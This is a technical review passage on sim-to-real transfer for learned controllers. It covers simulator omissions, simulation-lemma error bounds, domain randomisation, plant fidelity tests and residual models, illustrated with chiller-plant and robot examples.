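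### Hazards that the simulator leaves out

A controller cannot learn to avoid a hazard that never appears in the simulator. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, tested an object-finding policy on a four-legged robot in a university building. In two of the 66 trials, the operator had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through glass that its sensors had not detected. In five others, it entered an off-limits area.

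The real robot succeeded in 45.5 per cent of trials, compared with 53.9 per cent in an earlier simulation. Excluding seven failed trials that involved hazards missing from the simulation raises the real robot's success rate to 50.8 per cent. These hazards may explain much of the difference, but the comparison is rough because the real tests also included smaller objects and the researchers had to adapt the software for the robot.

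Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and temperature changes among the effects that robot simulators often omit. They also point out that simulators seldom include real systems' safety mechanisms. In a real plant, for example, an interlock might shut down a chiller after a pressure alarm. A policy trained in a simulator without that interlock has never had to run the plant after suddenly losing that chiller. The interlock protects the chiller, but the policy's next action may make conditions worse elsewhere.

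Engineers can reduce this risk with a fault library, a collection of simulated failures that every policy is tested against. DeepMind's simulator can already add sensor noise and drift, and vary the weather and starting conditions. A library of 20 faults, tested singly, in pairs and in groups of three, would have 1,350 cases. Simulating one day of each case at DeepMind's speed would take 45 days on one copy of the simulator, or about 11 hours on 100 copies. Testing each case at several loads and times of day would multiply that time.

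A simulator's fault library covers only the failures that somebody thought to include. Its predictions are also hard to check, because plants have few records of serious faults and nobody wants to cause faults to get more. If the simulated pump slows down gradually when it fails but the real pump stops at once, the policy may learn to respond too slowly.

### When the plant changes but the simulator does not

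A simulator that was accurate when calibrated becomes less accurate as the plant wears, fouls or is repaired. Even improving the equipment can cause trouble. In the small chiller example, the water's excess temperature follows x' = 0.9x + 0.5u, where u is the change in setpoint. Suppose dirt has halved the effect of u by the time engineers calibrate the simulator, so they correctly use x' = 0.9x + 0.25u. In this simulator, the policy u = −3.6x removes the whole excess in one step.

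Then a maintenance crew cleans the chiller and its effect returns to 0.5. The same policy now gives x' = 0.9x − 1.8x = −0.9x. Water that is 1 degree too warm becomes 0.9 degrees too cold at the next step, then 0.81 degrees too warm, and so on. If cleaning had raised the effect above about 0.53, the swings would have grown instead of shrinking. The old simulator would still show perfect control.

Regular recalibration can detect such a change, but records made under a single fixed policy, like the logs in the first section, don't contain enough information to correct the model. An engineer who keeps the old value of 0.25 and adjusts only the other coefficient will get x' = 0x + 0.25u, which fits the new records exactly but wrongly implies that the setpoint should be left alone.

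Recalibration can also copy a sensor fault into the simulator. If a thermometer drifts and reads 1 degree too high, the refitted model may underestimate the plant's cooling capacity. Engineers therefore need to check the instruments before they fit the model. They also need to recalibrate both at fixed intervals and after maintenance.

### False confidence from a clean simulated record

If a policy runs for a million simulated days without causing damage, and those days are independent and representative of the simulated conditions, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the policy causes damage on fewer than about three days per million in the simulator. The damage rate on the real plant could be higher.

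Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the simulator omits an effect which would make the policy damage the plant within a year. Another million days without damage in the same simulator would not change that probability, because an omitted effect cannot appear in the simulation. Only evidence about the effect itself, such as a plant measurement or a review of the simulator's equations, can change it.

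A policy that passes in a simulator has been shown to handle only the hazards and responses that the simulator models. A clean record in simulation is therefore dangerous if managers treat it as a reason to widen the controller's permitted range or remove a safeguard. Simulation is still useful for rejecting policies, since one that often fails under simulated conditions known to be realistic is unlikely to be safe on the plant.

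### Benchmark simulators

Some simulators do not represent any particular plant. Hein and colleagues designed the Industrial Benchmark to be as difficult as real industrial control, but state that it is not meant to approximate any real system. The controller adjusts three settings (velocity, gain and shift), while an outside variable represents something like the load on a power station. The controller sees six values at each step, but a complete description of the state needs at least 20. The random error in the consumption reading grows with consumption. The best policy keeps changing the shift setting.

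These features make the benchmark useful for comparing learning algorithms under delays, noise and hidden states. Everyone can run the same test without confidential plant data. In an initial experiment, Hein and colleagues collected 10,000 steps of random actions, which earned an average reward of about −291. Two learning methods used these data to find policies that averaged roughly −270.

Such a result does not justify using a controller on a real plant. No turbine has a setting that corresponds to the benchmark's "shift", and the benchmark's fatigue equation does not predict when a particular blade will crack. Even the ranking of the algorithms may not hold on a real plant, because a simulation can be too simple or pose artificial difficulties, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. BurnSim has the same limitation. The safe-exploration method of Hans and colleagues caused no fatal transitions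 in BurnSim, which supports trying the method elsewhere, but engineers would still have to train and test a new policy for each real turbine.

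## How faithful must the simulator be for its results to hold on the plant?

No simulator matches its plant exactly, so engineers need to know how much error they can accept. General mathematical guarantees require an accuracy that almost no plant model reaches. But policies from quite crude simulators have worked on real machines, because the effect of an error depends on where it occurs and how the plant responds to it.

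### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's value on the plant can differ from its value in the simulator. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration.

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is also between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. A policy's value is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. It is at most 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

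The model error ε is the total variation distance between the simulator's prediction and the plant's behaviour, meaning the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. For example, if an action trips a chiller in 2.0 per cent of cases on the plant but 1.9 per cent in the simulator, and the two otherwise agree, ε is 0.001. The lemma assumes that the error is at most ε for every state and action. If the simulator also gives the correct rewards, the proof takes five steps:

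1. Run the same policy on the plant and in the simulator from the same state. Let D be the largest difference in value that any starting state can produce.
2. The first rewards are equal, so any difference comes from the next state onwards and is multiplied by γ.
3. At worst, the misplaced probability ε goes to the worst possible state instead of the best one. Their values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this adds at most γε/(1 − γ).
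4. Even from the same next state, the later values can differ by up to D, which adds at most γD.
5. Therefore D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, which gives D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the value can be wrong by up to 9.9 on a scale of 100. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 99, which is useless because the error can't exceed 100 anyway.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a longer horizon increases both the effect of each error and the number of errors. Reward errors have a smaller effect, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also points out. If each simulated reward is off by up to 0.01, the value changes by at most 1 point out of 100.

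The simple formula exaggerates, because it adds a new error of ε at every step even after all the probability has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead calculate how much probability the two systems must still share. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε)^t, which leads to a tighter limit:

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

No smaller limit holds in general, because one pair of systems reaches this one exactly. The first system earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. The second does too, except that at each step it has a probability ε of permanently entering a state that earns nothing. The first is like a simulator that omits the plant's breakdowns. If the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down at each step, the simulator overestimates the policy's value by 9 points out of 100.

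A policy that is optimal in the simulator may also perform worse on the plant than the plant's optimal policy. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the limit above, or about 18 points for ε = 0.001.

### The probability of damage

A similar argument applies to safety if damage is treated as a state that the plant never leaves. At each step, the simulator's and the plant's probability distributions over the next state overlap by at least 1 − ε, so over H steps the chance of damage can differ by at most Hε. If ε is 0.001, this bound is 28.8 per cent for a day of 288 five-minute steps, even for a policy that never causes damage in the simulator. The tighter bound, 1 − (1 − ε)^H, is 25.0 per cent.

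| Error per step, ε | Value error out of 100, simple limit | Value error, tight limit | Extra chance of damage in a day, simple limit | Extra chance of damage, tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 28.8% | 25.0% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | No limit | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | No limit | 90.8 | No limit | 100% |

A simulated record without damage can, on its own, guarantee less than a 1 per cent chance of damage in a year on the plant only if ε is below about one in ten million. Nobody could confirm such a small error from plant data, because a plant produces only about 105,000 five-minute records a year.

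### Why these limits are worst cases

Total variation ignores how far apart two states are. If the simulator predicts exactly 7.0°C and the plant always reaches 7.1°C, ε is 1, the largest possible error, even though the difference may not matter. Random disturbances lower ε by making the two temperature distributions overlap. But even with disturbances of 0.2°C (one standard deviation), keeping ε at 0.001 requires the simulator to predict the average temperature to within 0.0005°C, which is far more accurate than ordinary thermometers.

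The effect of a small simulator error depends on whether the plant reduces or amplifies it. Under its existing controller, the small chiller plant from the first section follows x' = 0.7x, where x is the number of degrees above target. If the simulator is wrong by up to 0.1 degrees at each step, the errors add up to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or 0.33 degrees, no matter how long the run is. In the BurnSim turbine at fuel 0.90, the humming multiplies by 1.8 at every step, so an error of 0.1 becomes 1.9 after five steps. So the simulator needs to be most accurate where disturbances grow.

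The lemma also assumes the maximum error everywhere, but only errors in the states a policy visits affect its value. The simple formula still holds if ε is the average error over the states that the policy reaches on the plant, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. Suppose the simulator has an error of 0.01 in some states and none elsewhere. If the policy spends 1 per cent of its weighted time in the faulty states, the average error is 0.0001, and the limit on the value error falls from 99 to 0.99.

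This helps only if engineers know which states the policy will visit. The 2022 survey gives a version of the lemma with two terms, one for the model's average error on the data used to fit it and one for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Learning reduces the first term if it improves the model, but exploration increases the second. An error can also do harm in a state the policy never visits, if it makes a good operating region look bad in the simulator and so leads the policy to avoid it.

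Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the real system, from the performance gap, the difference in one policy's results between the two. They write that a simulator does not have to copy reality exactly for the performance gap to be small, because a policy can be robust to the differences. However, a small performance gap is not enough on its own, because a policy that performs equally badly in both the simulator and the real system has a gap of zero.

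### A pendulum and its missing friction

A laboratory study shows how a seemingly harmless simplification can make a policy fail. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained two controllers to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart. Each controller was a small neural network that set the motor's voltage from the positions and speeds of the cart and pendulum. During training, it earned a reward for every hundredth of a second in which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright.

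The two controllers had the same network structure and learning algorithm but trained on different models. The detailed model included friction on the cart, friction at the pendulum's hinge and the motor's inertia. The simplified model left out all three and part of the pendulum's rotational energy, and it used linear approximations of the nonlinear equations of motion. Both controllers learned to balance the pendulum in simulation. The controller trained on the simplified model also balanced it in the detailed simulation, although the cart swung slightly beyond the 0.2-metre limit.

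Xu and Tran then ran each controller five times on the real equipment. The controller from the simplified model failed in three runs. The pendulum fell after about 5 seconds in one run, and the cart ran off its track after about 4 seconds in another and after almost 30 in a third. In the other two runs, the controller kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The controller from the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

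To find the cause, Xu and Tran calculated how strongly each of 12 parameters affected the motion in the detailed model. Cart friction ranked fifth with the controller that failed and ninth with the one that worked. Hinge friction and motor inertia ranked near the bottom with both. Xu and Tran conclude that the missing cart friction contributed significantly to the failure. This is plausible, but the simplified model differed from the detailed one in several ways, and they did not isolate the effect of cart friction by restoring it alone and retraining.

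The simplified model kept the motor's braking effect but left out cart friction, which was also a sizeable omission. By the paper's parameter values, friction accounts for about 41 per cent of the total resistance to the cart's movement.

Omitting it had looked reasonable at first because, without a controller, the omitted parameters had little effect on the motion over the first second. A parameter's importance depends on the policy, as the small chiller plant also shows. With u = −kx, the equation x' = 0.9x + bu becomes x' = (0.9 − bk)x. An error of 0.01 in b changes the multiplier by 0.004 under the old policy, where k = 0.4, but by 0.036 under an aggressive policy with k = 3.6. A simulator that is accurate enough for the existing controller may therefore be too inaccurate for a learned one.

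A wider set of simulated tests could have given a warning. Xu and Tran started the simulated systems from 80,979 combinations of position and speed, many of them much harder than a normal start. The controller from the simplified model succeeded from 33 per cent of them in its own model and from 20 per cent in the detailed one. The other controller succeeded from 57 per cent in the detailed model. The percentages depend on how they chose the starting points, but the comparison exposed a weakness that normal starts had barely revealed.

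### When the simulator's sensors are too clean

A simulator can reproduce the system perfectly and still produce a useless policy if it gives the policy unrealistic measurements. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* with the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They chose a game because it carries no risk of damage, and their equipment cost less than $400, excluding computers.

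One agent trained in each of three set-ups, for 10 million steps and with the same algorithm. In the first, the simulator, the agent received the game's image directly, and the game waited for each action. In the second, a camera filmed the screen, but the game still waited. In the third, the camera filmed a second computer, the agent pressed keys through an electronic keyboard, and the game kept running at 60 frames per second whether or not the agent was ready.

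The scores below are averages of the middle half of 100 test games. A score of 0 equals random play and 1 equals an average human player.

| Set-up | Training time | Agent trained in this set-up | Agent trained in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera, game waits | 8.2 days | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Camera and keyboard, game keeps running | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.02 |

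The simulator-trained agent lost almost all its skill when it had to use the camera, even before it had to play in real time or use the keyboard. The game's rules and the ball's movement had not changed. Zhou and colleagues found that the camera image was slightly distorted, darker and blurred, with somewhat different colours. A person would have had no trouble playing from it.

Training on hardware did not make the agents robust either. When the researchers moved the cropped image up by 5 pixels, both hardware-trained agents dropped to 0.02. The experiment shows that transfer can fail completely, but not how often it does, because it covers only one game, with one agent per set-up and no attempt to vary the images during training.

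Plant controllers usually read a few dozen numbers instead of a camera image, so they have fewer ways to fail like this. But a simulator may give the controller the exact water temperature, while the plant gives it a delayed reading from a thermometer that is half a degree off. Chua and colleagues had a related problem with their object-finding robot. Blur and distortion in the real camera hid even large objects such as wheelie bins, so they had to lower the software's confidence threshold for reporting an object.

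### When a simpler simulator transfers better

*Rethinking Sim2Real* reports the opposite result to the pendulum study. The researchers trained four-legged robots in two kinds of simulation to walk to a given point indoors. The detailed simulation calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second. The simple one ignored the legs and moved the robot's body once a second to wherever its commanded speed would take it.

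They then tested the policies on a real Spot robot over the same five routes in an office lobby. The policy from the simple simulator completed all five, while policies from the detailed simulator succeeded 20 to 60 per cent of the time. Five routes are a small sample, and a policy with a true success rate of 55 per cent would complete all five about one time in twenty. In the larger simulated tests, with 1,100 runs per condition, policies trained without leg physics also usually did better, even when the test simulator included leg physics.

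The paper gives two reasons. First, the simple simulator was so much faster that its policies learned from ten times as much data in less than half the time. Second, the policies trained in the detailed simulator had adapted to errors in its physics. One policy succeeded in about 50 per cent of runs in the simulator it had trained in, but in only 22 per cent in another simulator with the same physics engine.

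Spot worked despite the missing leg physics because its built-in controller moved the legs and kept the robot upright, while the learned policy chose only the direction and speed. The pendulum controller, however, set the motor voltage itself, and friction directly affected the result of every action.

How detailed the simulator must be depends on what the policy controls. If the policy chooses a chilled-water setpoint every five minutes, and a local controller reliably brings the water to that setpoint within a minute or two, the simulator may not need a detailed model of the valve. It does need to model when the local controller can no longer keep up, for example because the valve is fully open. If the policy moves the valve directly, the simulator needs to model the valve's friction, speed and play.

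### Domain randomisation

When engineers don't know a parameter exactly, they can train the policy on many versions of the simulator with different values, a method called domain randomisation. At the start of each training run, the program draws values for the uncertain parameters, such as pump efficiency, pipe resistance or sensor offset, from chosen ranges. The policy cannot rely on any single value, so it has to work reasonably well across the whole range.

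Suppose the engineers at the small chiller plant know that the excess shrinks by a tenth per step without control, but are unsure of b, the effect of the setpoint. They want a policy u = −kx that removes as much of the excess as possible in one step, so they choose the k that performs best under the worst possible value of b.

| Range of b in training | Best k | Excess left after one step, worst case |
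|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1.8 | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2.4 | 30% |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 3.27 | 74% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 90% |

The second row shows both the benefit and the drawback of randomisation. The policy tuned to a dirty chiller in the previous section is unstable for b above about 0.53, while the randomised policy with k = 2.4 remains stable up to 0.79. But if b is 0.5, the randomised policy leaves the water overcooled by 30 per cent of the original excess, while a policy tuned to the correct value removes the excess exactly.

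Performance gets worse as the ranges widen. In the third row, the policy can be slower in the worst case than the old controller was on the true plant. In the last row, the action may work in either direction, so the best choice is to do nothing. Most training optimises average performance instead of the worst case, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. Averaging also adds a risk, because a policy can perform well on average and still cause damage in a simulator version that comes up only once in a hundred runs.

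A policy with memory can recover some of the lost performance by working out which version it is in. In the second row, it could start with k = 2.4, observe the change in temperature, calculate b and remove the rest of the excess in the next step. Xu and Tran mention earlier work in which policies with this kind of memory, trained in a rough simulator with randomised parameters, transferred successfully. In a noisy plant, the policy would need more than one step to estimate b, and some parameters affect the readings only when it is too late to respond.

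Randomisation also depends on sensible parameter ranges. The logs in the first section were consistent with a setpoint that works backwards, so engineers with no other information would have to include negative values of b in the range. One small experiment on the plant would rule out those values and improve the policy more than any amount of further simulation.

No range of parameter values helps with an effect that has no parameter in the simulator, such as the reactor's omitted side reaction in the previous section. Adding random noise covers some small unknown effects, but the noise largely averages out, while an omitted effect often pushes the plant in the same direction at every step.

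### Simulation-gap functions

A simulation-gap function estimates the model's error separately for each state and action, instead of using one worst-case number. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) builds this function by comparing a simple mathematical model with a more realistic system. The method starts both from the same state, applies the same action for one step and records how far apart they end up. It repeats this over a fine grid of states and actions, then trains a neural network whose output is meant to be above the recorded difference at every grid point. Finally, it adds a margin to cover points between the samples, based on how steeply the difference can change.

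The controller design treats this gap as a disturbance. If the model predicts a position of 2.0 metres and the gap there is 0.1 metres, the controller has to be safe for every position from 1.9 to 2.1 metres. It can therefore take bolder actions where the model is more accurate.

In one test, a wheeled robot had to reach a target without touching obstacles. A controller designed from the simple model alone hit an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function reached the target. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extended the method to systems with random behaviour. In 1,000 runs from the same starting point, their earlier method, which ignored randomness, led to 44 collisions, while the new one led to none.

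Neither paper used a real robot. The "real" system was a more detailed simulator, Gazebo for the wheeled robots and PyBullet for a pendulum. The results therefore show that a controller designed on a simple model can work in a more detailed simulator. They don't show how the remaining differences between that simulator and a physical machine would affect the controller, a question both papers leave for future work.

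The 2026 guarantee is also weaker than the collision count suggests. It holds with about 96 per cent confidence and applies to the average path over many runs, not to each run. The published gap for position is also puzzlingly large. It is about 0.112 metres per step, but the robot can move at most 0.01 metres in a step of 0.01 seconds. A disturbance that large could overpower any command, so the published bound cannot by itself explain why the robot never hit anything.

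The method would be difficult to apply to a plant. The program has to start the system in every sampled state, which is impossible in a working refinery. The grid would also be far too large, since ten values for each of the 50 sensor readings at the chiller plants would make 10^50 states. Engineers can still calculate the gap for each step in the plant's records to see where it is large, but this gives no guarantee for states the plant has not visited.

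### Fidelity tests on the plant

A plant engineer can test a simulator without any of these guarantees, but must first decide how much error to accept, which depends on the policy's safety margin. If the chilled water must stay at or below 7.2°C and the policy's highest temperature in simulation is 6.8°C, the simulator can underestimate the peak by up to 0.4°C without the plant exceeding the limit. If the policy peaked at 7.1°C in simulation, the simulator could underestimate by only 0.1°C. When a simulator fails the test, giving the policy a wider margin may take less work than improving the model.

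**Step responses.** The engineer runs a small step test on the plant, repeats it in the simulator from the same starting state, and compares the two curves. The final value alone is not enough. For a constant change u in the setpoint, both of these models eventually change the water temperature by 5u:

- Plant: x' = 0.9x + 0.5u
- Simulator: x' = 0.95x + 0.25u

With five-minute steps, the plant completes 63 per cent of its response in about 47 minutes, while the simulator takes about 97. In the simulator, the policy u = −3.8x removes the whole excess in one step. On the plant, the same policy gives x' = −x, so the water swings forever between one degree too warm and one degree too cold. An engineer who compared the speeds of the two responses would find the fault before using the policy.

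The test should include steps in both directions and at several loads, because a valve may stick on the way up but not on the way down. Repeating some steps on the plant also helps. If the plant's responses to two identical steps differ by 0.2°C, there is little point in making the simulator match either response more closely than that.

**Delays.** The engineer records when the controller sends a command, when the equipment moves and when the sensor first responds. Pipes delay the response for longer at low flow, so one measurement is not enough. Many simulators also pause while the policy calculates its next action, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but a plant keeps running. The policy u = −1.8x works perfectly on the small chiller plant if it receives each temperature immediately. Older readings quickly make it worse:

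| Age of the temperature reading | Result of u = −1.8x |
|---|---|
| Current | The excess disappears in one step |
| One step old (5 minutes) | Swings that shrink by about 5% per step |
| Two steps old (10 minutes) | Swings that grow by about 10% per step |

**Held-out disturbances.** Most plants have records of a few real disturbances, such as a pump trip or a sudden rise in load. The engineer leaves some of these out when calibrating the simulator, then starts the simulator in the state just before each one and replays the recorded actions and weather. Comparing the peak temperature, the time to reach it and the time to recover is more informative than averaging the error over a day, which can hide a large mistake that lasts ten minutes. The engineer should hold out whole events, because a random selection of records would leave part of every event in the calibration data, and neighbouring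 records are too similar for the test to be independent.

Upsets are valuable tests of the simulator because they take the plant closer to its limits than normal operation does, but they are usually few. If the simulator passes on all ten of ten upsets, and these are typical of future ones, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that it would fail on fewer than about 26 per cent of future upsets.

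**Sensitivity to each action.** An engineer can also check a simulator by changing one setting at a time, as Luo and colleagues did with their networks. Raising and lowering each of 12 settings from 20 recorded states takes 480 simulated steps, or 80 minutes at the speed of DeepMind's cooling simulator. The engineer then compares the direction and size of each effect with step tests and what the operators know. Effects in the wrong direction need fixing first, because a policy trained on them will push the plant the wrong way.

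The engineer should then vary the simulator's parameters, one at a time and within their likely ranges, while the learned policy is in control. As the pendulum study showed, running this test without the learned policy can give a misleading ranking of the parameters. If a 10 per cent change in pipe resistance barely affects the result, a rough estimate is good enough. If the same change brings the simulated plant near a limit, the engineer needs to measure the resistance on the real plant. The test should also vary sensor offsets.

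**The simulator's time step.** Aljalbout and colleagues list numerical integration among the sources of error, because a simulator calculates continuous motion in small time steps and the errors can build up over a long run. A simple check, which needs no plant data, is to halve the time step and repeat the simulation. If the result changes noticeably, the original step was too large.

Retraining the policy can make earlier test results irrelevant, because the new policy may visit different states. The engineer can compare the loads, temperatures and settings the new policy reaches in simulation with those the tests covered. Where the policy goes outside the tested conditions, the engineer can either test the plant there, if that is safe, or prevent the policy from operating there.

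## How can simulated and real exploration be combined?

A simulator that is too inaccurate to produce a finished policy can still reduce the exploration needed on the real plant. Engineers can use it to plan which data to collect, to initialize the controller, or to train it to avoid certain states. They can also use data from the plant to correct the simulator.

### Transferring exploration instead of the final policy

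A model can usually be less accurate when it is used to choose informative actions than when it is used to choose the best ones. For the small chiller plant, a simulator with half the true setpoint effect led to a policy that made the water swing between too warm and too cold. But the experiment from the first section, which alternates between u = −0.4x and u = −0.2x, reveals the true effect whatever value the simulator uses.

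In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the simulator to learn how to explore, then learn the final policy from real data. They first show how ordinary transfer can fail, using a version of the combination lock, a standard problem. The learner chooses between two actions at each of H steps. One state near the end determines which policy is best, and the learner can reach it only by choosing the first action every time. The simulator is correct up to that state but wrong about what follows, so the policy that is best in the simulator chooses the second action instead.

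With 20 steps, a learner that acts at random reaches the deciding state about once in 524,000 attempts. The simulator's best policy with occasional random actions added is even less likely to reach it, because that policy on its own always takes the second action. But a policy trained in the simulator to visit the deciding state also reaches it every time on the real system.

The algorithm has four steps:

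1. In the simulator, it learns a set of exploration policies that together cover all the features the simulator uses to predict the next state.
2. On the real system, it follows one of these policies up to a randomly chosen step and then acts at random. It spends half of the available runs this way.
3. It fits a Q function to the data, working backwards from the last step, and derives a policy from it.
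4. It uses the remaining runs to compare this policy with the simulator's best policy, and keeps the better one.

The random actions in step 2 matter because a policy that covers the simulator's features may miss some of the real system's features. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, if the simulator is accurate enough, the exploration policies get close enough to the missed states for a short random search to find them.

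### What the proof requires

The proof assumes that the simulator and the real system have the same states, actions and rewards, and that their transition probabilities never differ by more than a set limit. In both, a few features must determine the probabilities of the next state, and some policy must be able to reach every combination of features in the simulator. The functions that the learner fits must also be flexible enough to represent each update of Q exactly. Under these conditions, the number of real runs needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps. By contrast, random exploration in the combination lock needs about 1,000 times as many runs for every ten steps added.

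The number of runs that this proof shows to be sufficient grows polynomially, but doubling the number of steps still multiplies it by more than 65,000. The theorem also requires a very accurate simulator. With 10 features, 20 steps and 3 actions, the simulator's error per step must be below about one in 3.5 million, even in the best case. By the simulation lemma, a policy taken directly from such a simulator would lose at most about 0.0002 points out of 20, so the theorem would help only someone who wanted to get even closer to the optimum. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the simulator must be this accurate.

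### Tests on robot arms

The practical evidence is more encouraging. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm on a real robot arm that had to push a 75-millimetre-wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. In a simulator, they trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million steps, rewarding each one for progress on the task and for behaving differently from the others. They also trained a policy for the task itself, with varied table friction and noisy observations.

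The task policy failed on the real arm, and further training on the data it collected did not fix this in any of six runs. When the exploration policies also collected data, the same learning algorithm succeeded in all six. If the two methods were equally good, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 460 times.

In two other tests, an altered simulator took the place of the real system. In one, a robot had to touch a small hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick, and earned a reward only when it did. The transferred task policy never touched the ball, so the learner had no successes to learn from. The exploration policies touched it occasionally, which was enough for the robot to learn the task. In the other test, a robot had to hammer in a nail whose position and stiffness were far outside the training range. The task policy led to some learning, but it was slower and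 the final success rate was much lower than with the exploration policies.

However, the algorithm sets no limits on exploration, so wide coverage can be unsafe. An arm pushing a puck can do little damage, but in BurnSim, the simplified gas turbine, policies trained to cover every combination of fuel and humming would reach supercritical states much more reliably than random actions would. Before using such policies on a plant, engineers would have to define which states are worth covering and reject any policy that, in simulation, goes outside those states. On the plant, they would still need a safety function and a backup policy to check every action, including the random ones in step 2.

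### Fine-tuning with less exploration

Another way to combine the two is to train a policy in a simulator and then continue training it on the plant, with smaller random variations in its actions. *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied this for an organic Rankine cycle, which generates electricity by using low-temperature waste heat to boil an organic fluid, whose vapour drives an expander. The controller adjusts the pump speed to hold the superheat, which is how many degrees the vapour is above its boiling point, at a target value.

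One study began with 10,000 data points recorded under a conventional controller. A neural network was trained on 8,000 of these to predict the next state and tested on the other 2,000. The new controller trained with this network as its simulator, under a widely varying heat supply, and then continued training on what the paper calls the actual system.

This "actual system" was probably another simulation. Lin and colleagues give detailed equations for the evaporator but describe no physical equipment. They also trained a controller on it from scratch for thousands of episodes, which they consider impractical and unsafe on a physical plant. The pre-trained controller reached high rewards within a few episodes.

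They then repeated the fine-tuning three times at each of four exploration levels. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, so the middle column converts each variance into a typical change in pump speed.

| Exploration variance | Standard deviation, as a share of the pump-speed range | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | Slow improvement and a low final reward |
| 0.1 | 16% | High reward |
| 0.2 | 22% | High reward |
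| 0.35 | 30% | Worst result |

When the controller explored too little, it learned little about how the target system differed from the simulator, and when it explored too much, it moved so far from its pre-trained behaviour that it lost much of the benefit of pre-training. The best settings for learning may not be safe. Random changes of 16 per cent of the pump's range could be too large for a real evaporator, and the study reports rewards but not the number of unsafe steps. On a plant, engineers would have to set the upper limit on exploration from the safety margin and accept slower learning if necessary.

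The study's data came from a system whose superheat target changed at random every 100 seconds. This amounts to a special plant test, although the study presents historical data as a way to avoid such tests. Ordinary logs with a steady target might not have produced as good a simulator.

### Refitting the simulator

Engineers can also use each test on the plant to improve the simulator. The general recipe of Aljalbout and colleagues ends with testing the policy on the real system, adjusting the simulator's parameters and retraining. This works when the simulator's equations have the right form but the wrong numbers. When an important effect is missing, they recommend a residual model, which learns the simulator's errors. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the basic formula:

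f_real(s, a) ≈ f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a),

where f_sim is the simulator's prediction for state s and action a, and g is the learned correction.

Suppose a pump adds 0.1 degrees to the small chiller plant's water at every step, so the true plant is x' = 0.9x + 0.5u + 0.1. The engineer's simulator omits the pump heat and gives the setpoint half its true effect. The table shows three rounds of simulating, testing and refitting, with no measurement noise.

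| Round | Simulator | Its best policy | Plant test | Predicted x' | Measured x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x' = 0.9x + 0.25u | u = −3.6x | x = 1, u = 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | | | x = 1, u = −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | | | x = 1, u = −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | x' = x + 0.5u | u = −2x | x = 0.5, u = −1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | | | x = 0, u = 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | x' = x + 0.5u + 0.1(1 − x) | u = −1.8x − 0.2 | x = 0.5, u = −1.1 | 0 | 0 |

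In the first round, the engineer tries small setpoint changes instead of the simulator's aggressive policy. A single test at the usual action, u = −0.4, would have shown perfect agreement, because the two errors cancel there. Refitting both parameters to the three results gives the second simulator. It matches all three, but its estimate of the effect of x wrongly includes the pump heat, because every test started at x = 1.

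Tests from other temperatures reveal the mistake. The remaining error is 0.1 at x = 0, 0.05 at x = 0.5 and zero at x = 1, so the engineer adds the correction 0.1(1 − x), which makes the third simulator identical to the plant. On a real plant, noise would require more tests in each round, and the correction would rarely be so simple. A neural network fitted between x = 0 and x = 1 might also give a poor correction at x = 5.

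### Residual models in practice

*Learning on the Fly* (2025) uses a residual model to adapt the policy of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. A network takes the drone's position, orientation, velocity and command, and predicts the difference between the measured acceleration and the acceleration that the standard equations give.

For four-legged robots, *QuadVerse* (2026) corrects the simulator's inputs instead of its outputs. The researchers recorded about 10 minutes of real movement and replayed the commands in the simulator. They trained a network to adjust the commands so the simulated robot followed the recorded path, then froze the network and continued training the walking policy in the corrected simulator. They had calibrated ground contact beforehand so the network would not compensate for contact errors as if they were motor errors. They also limited the size of each correction.

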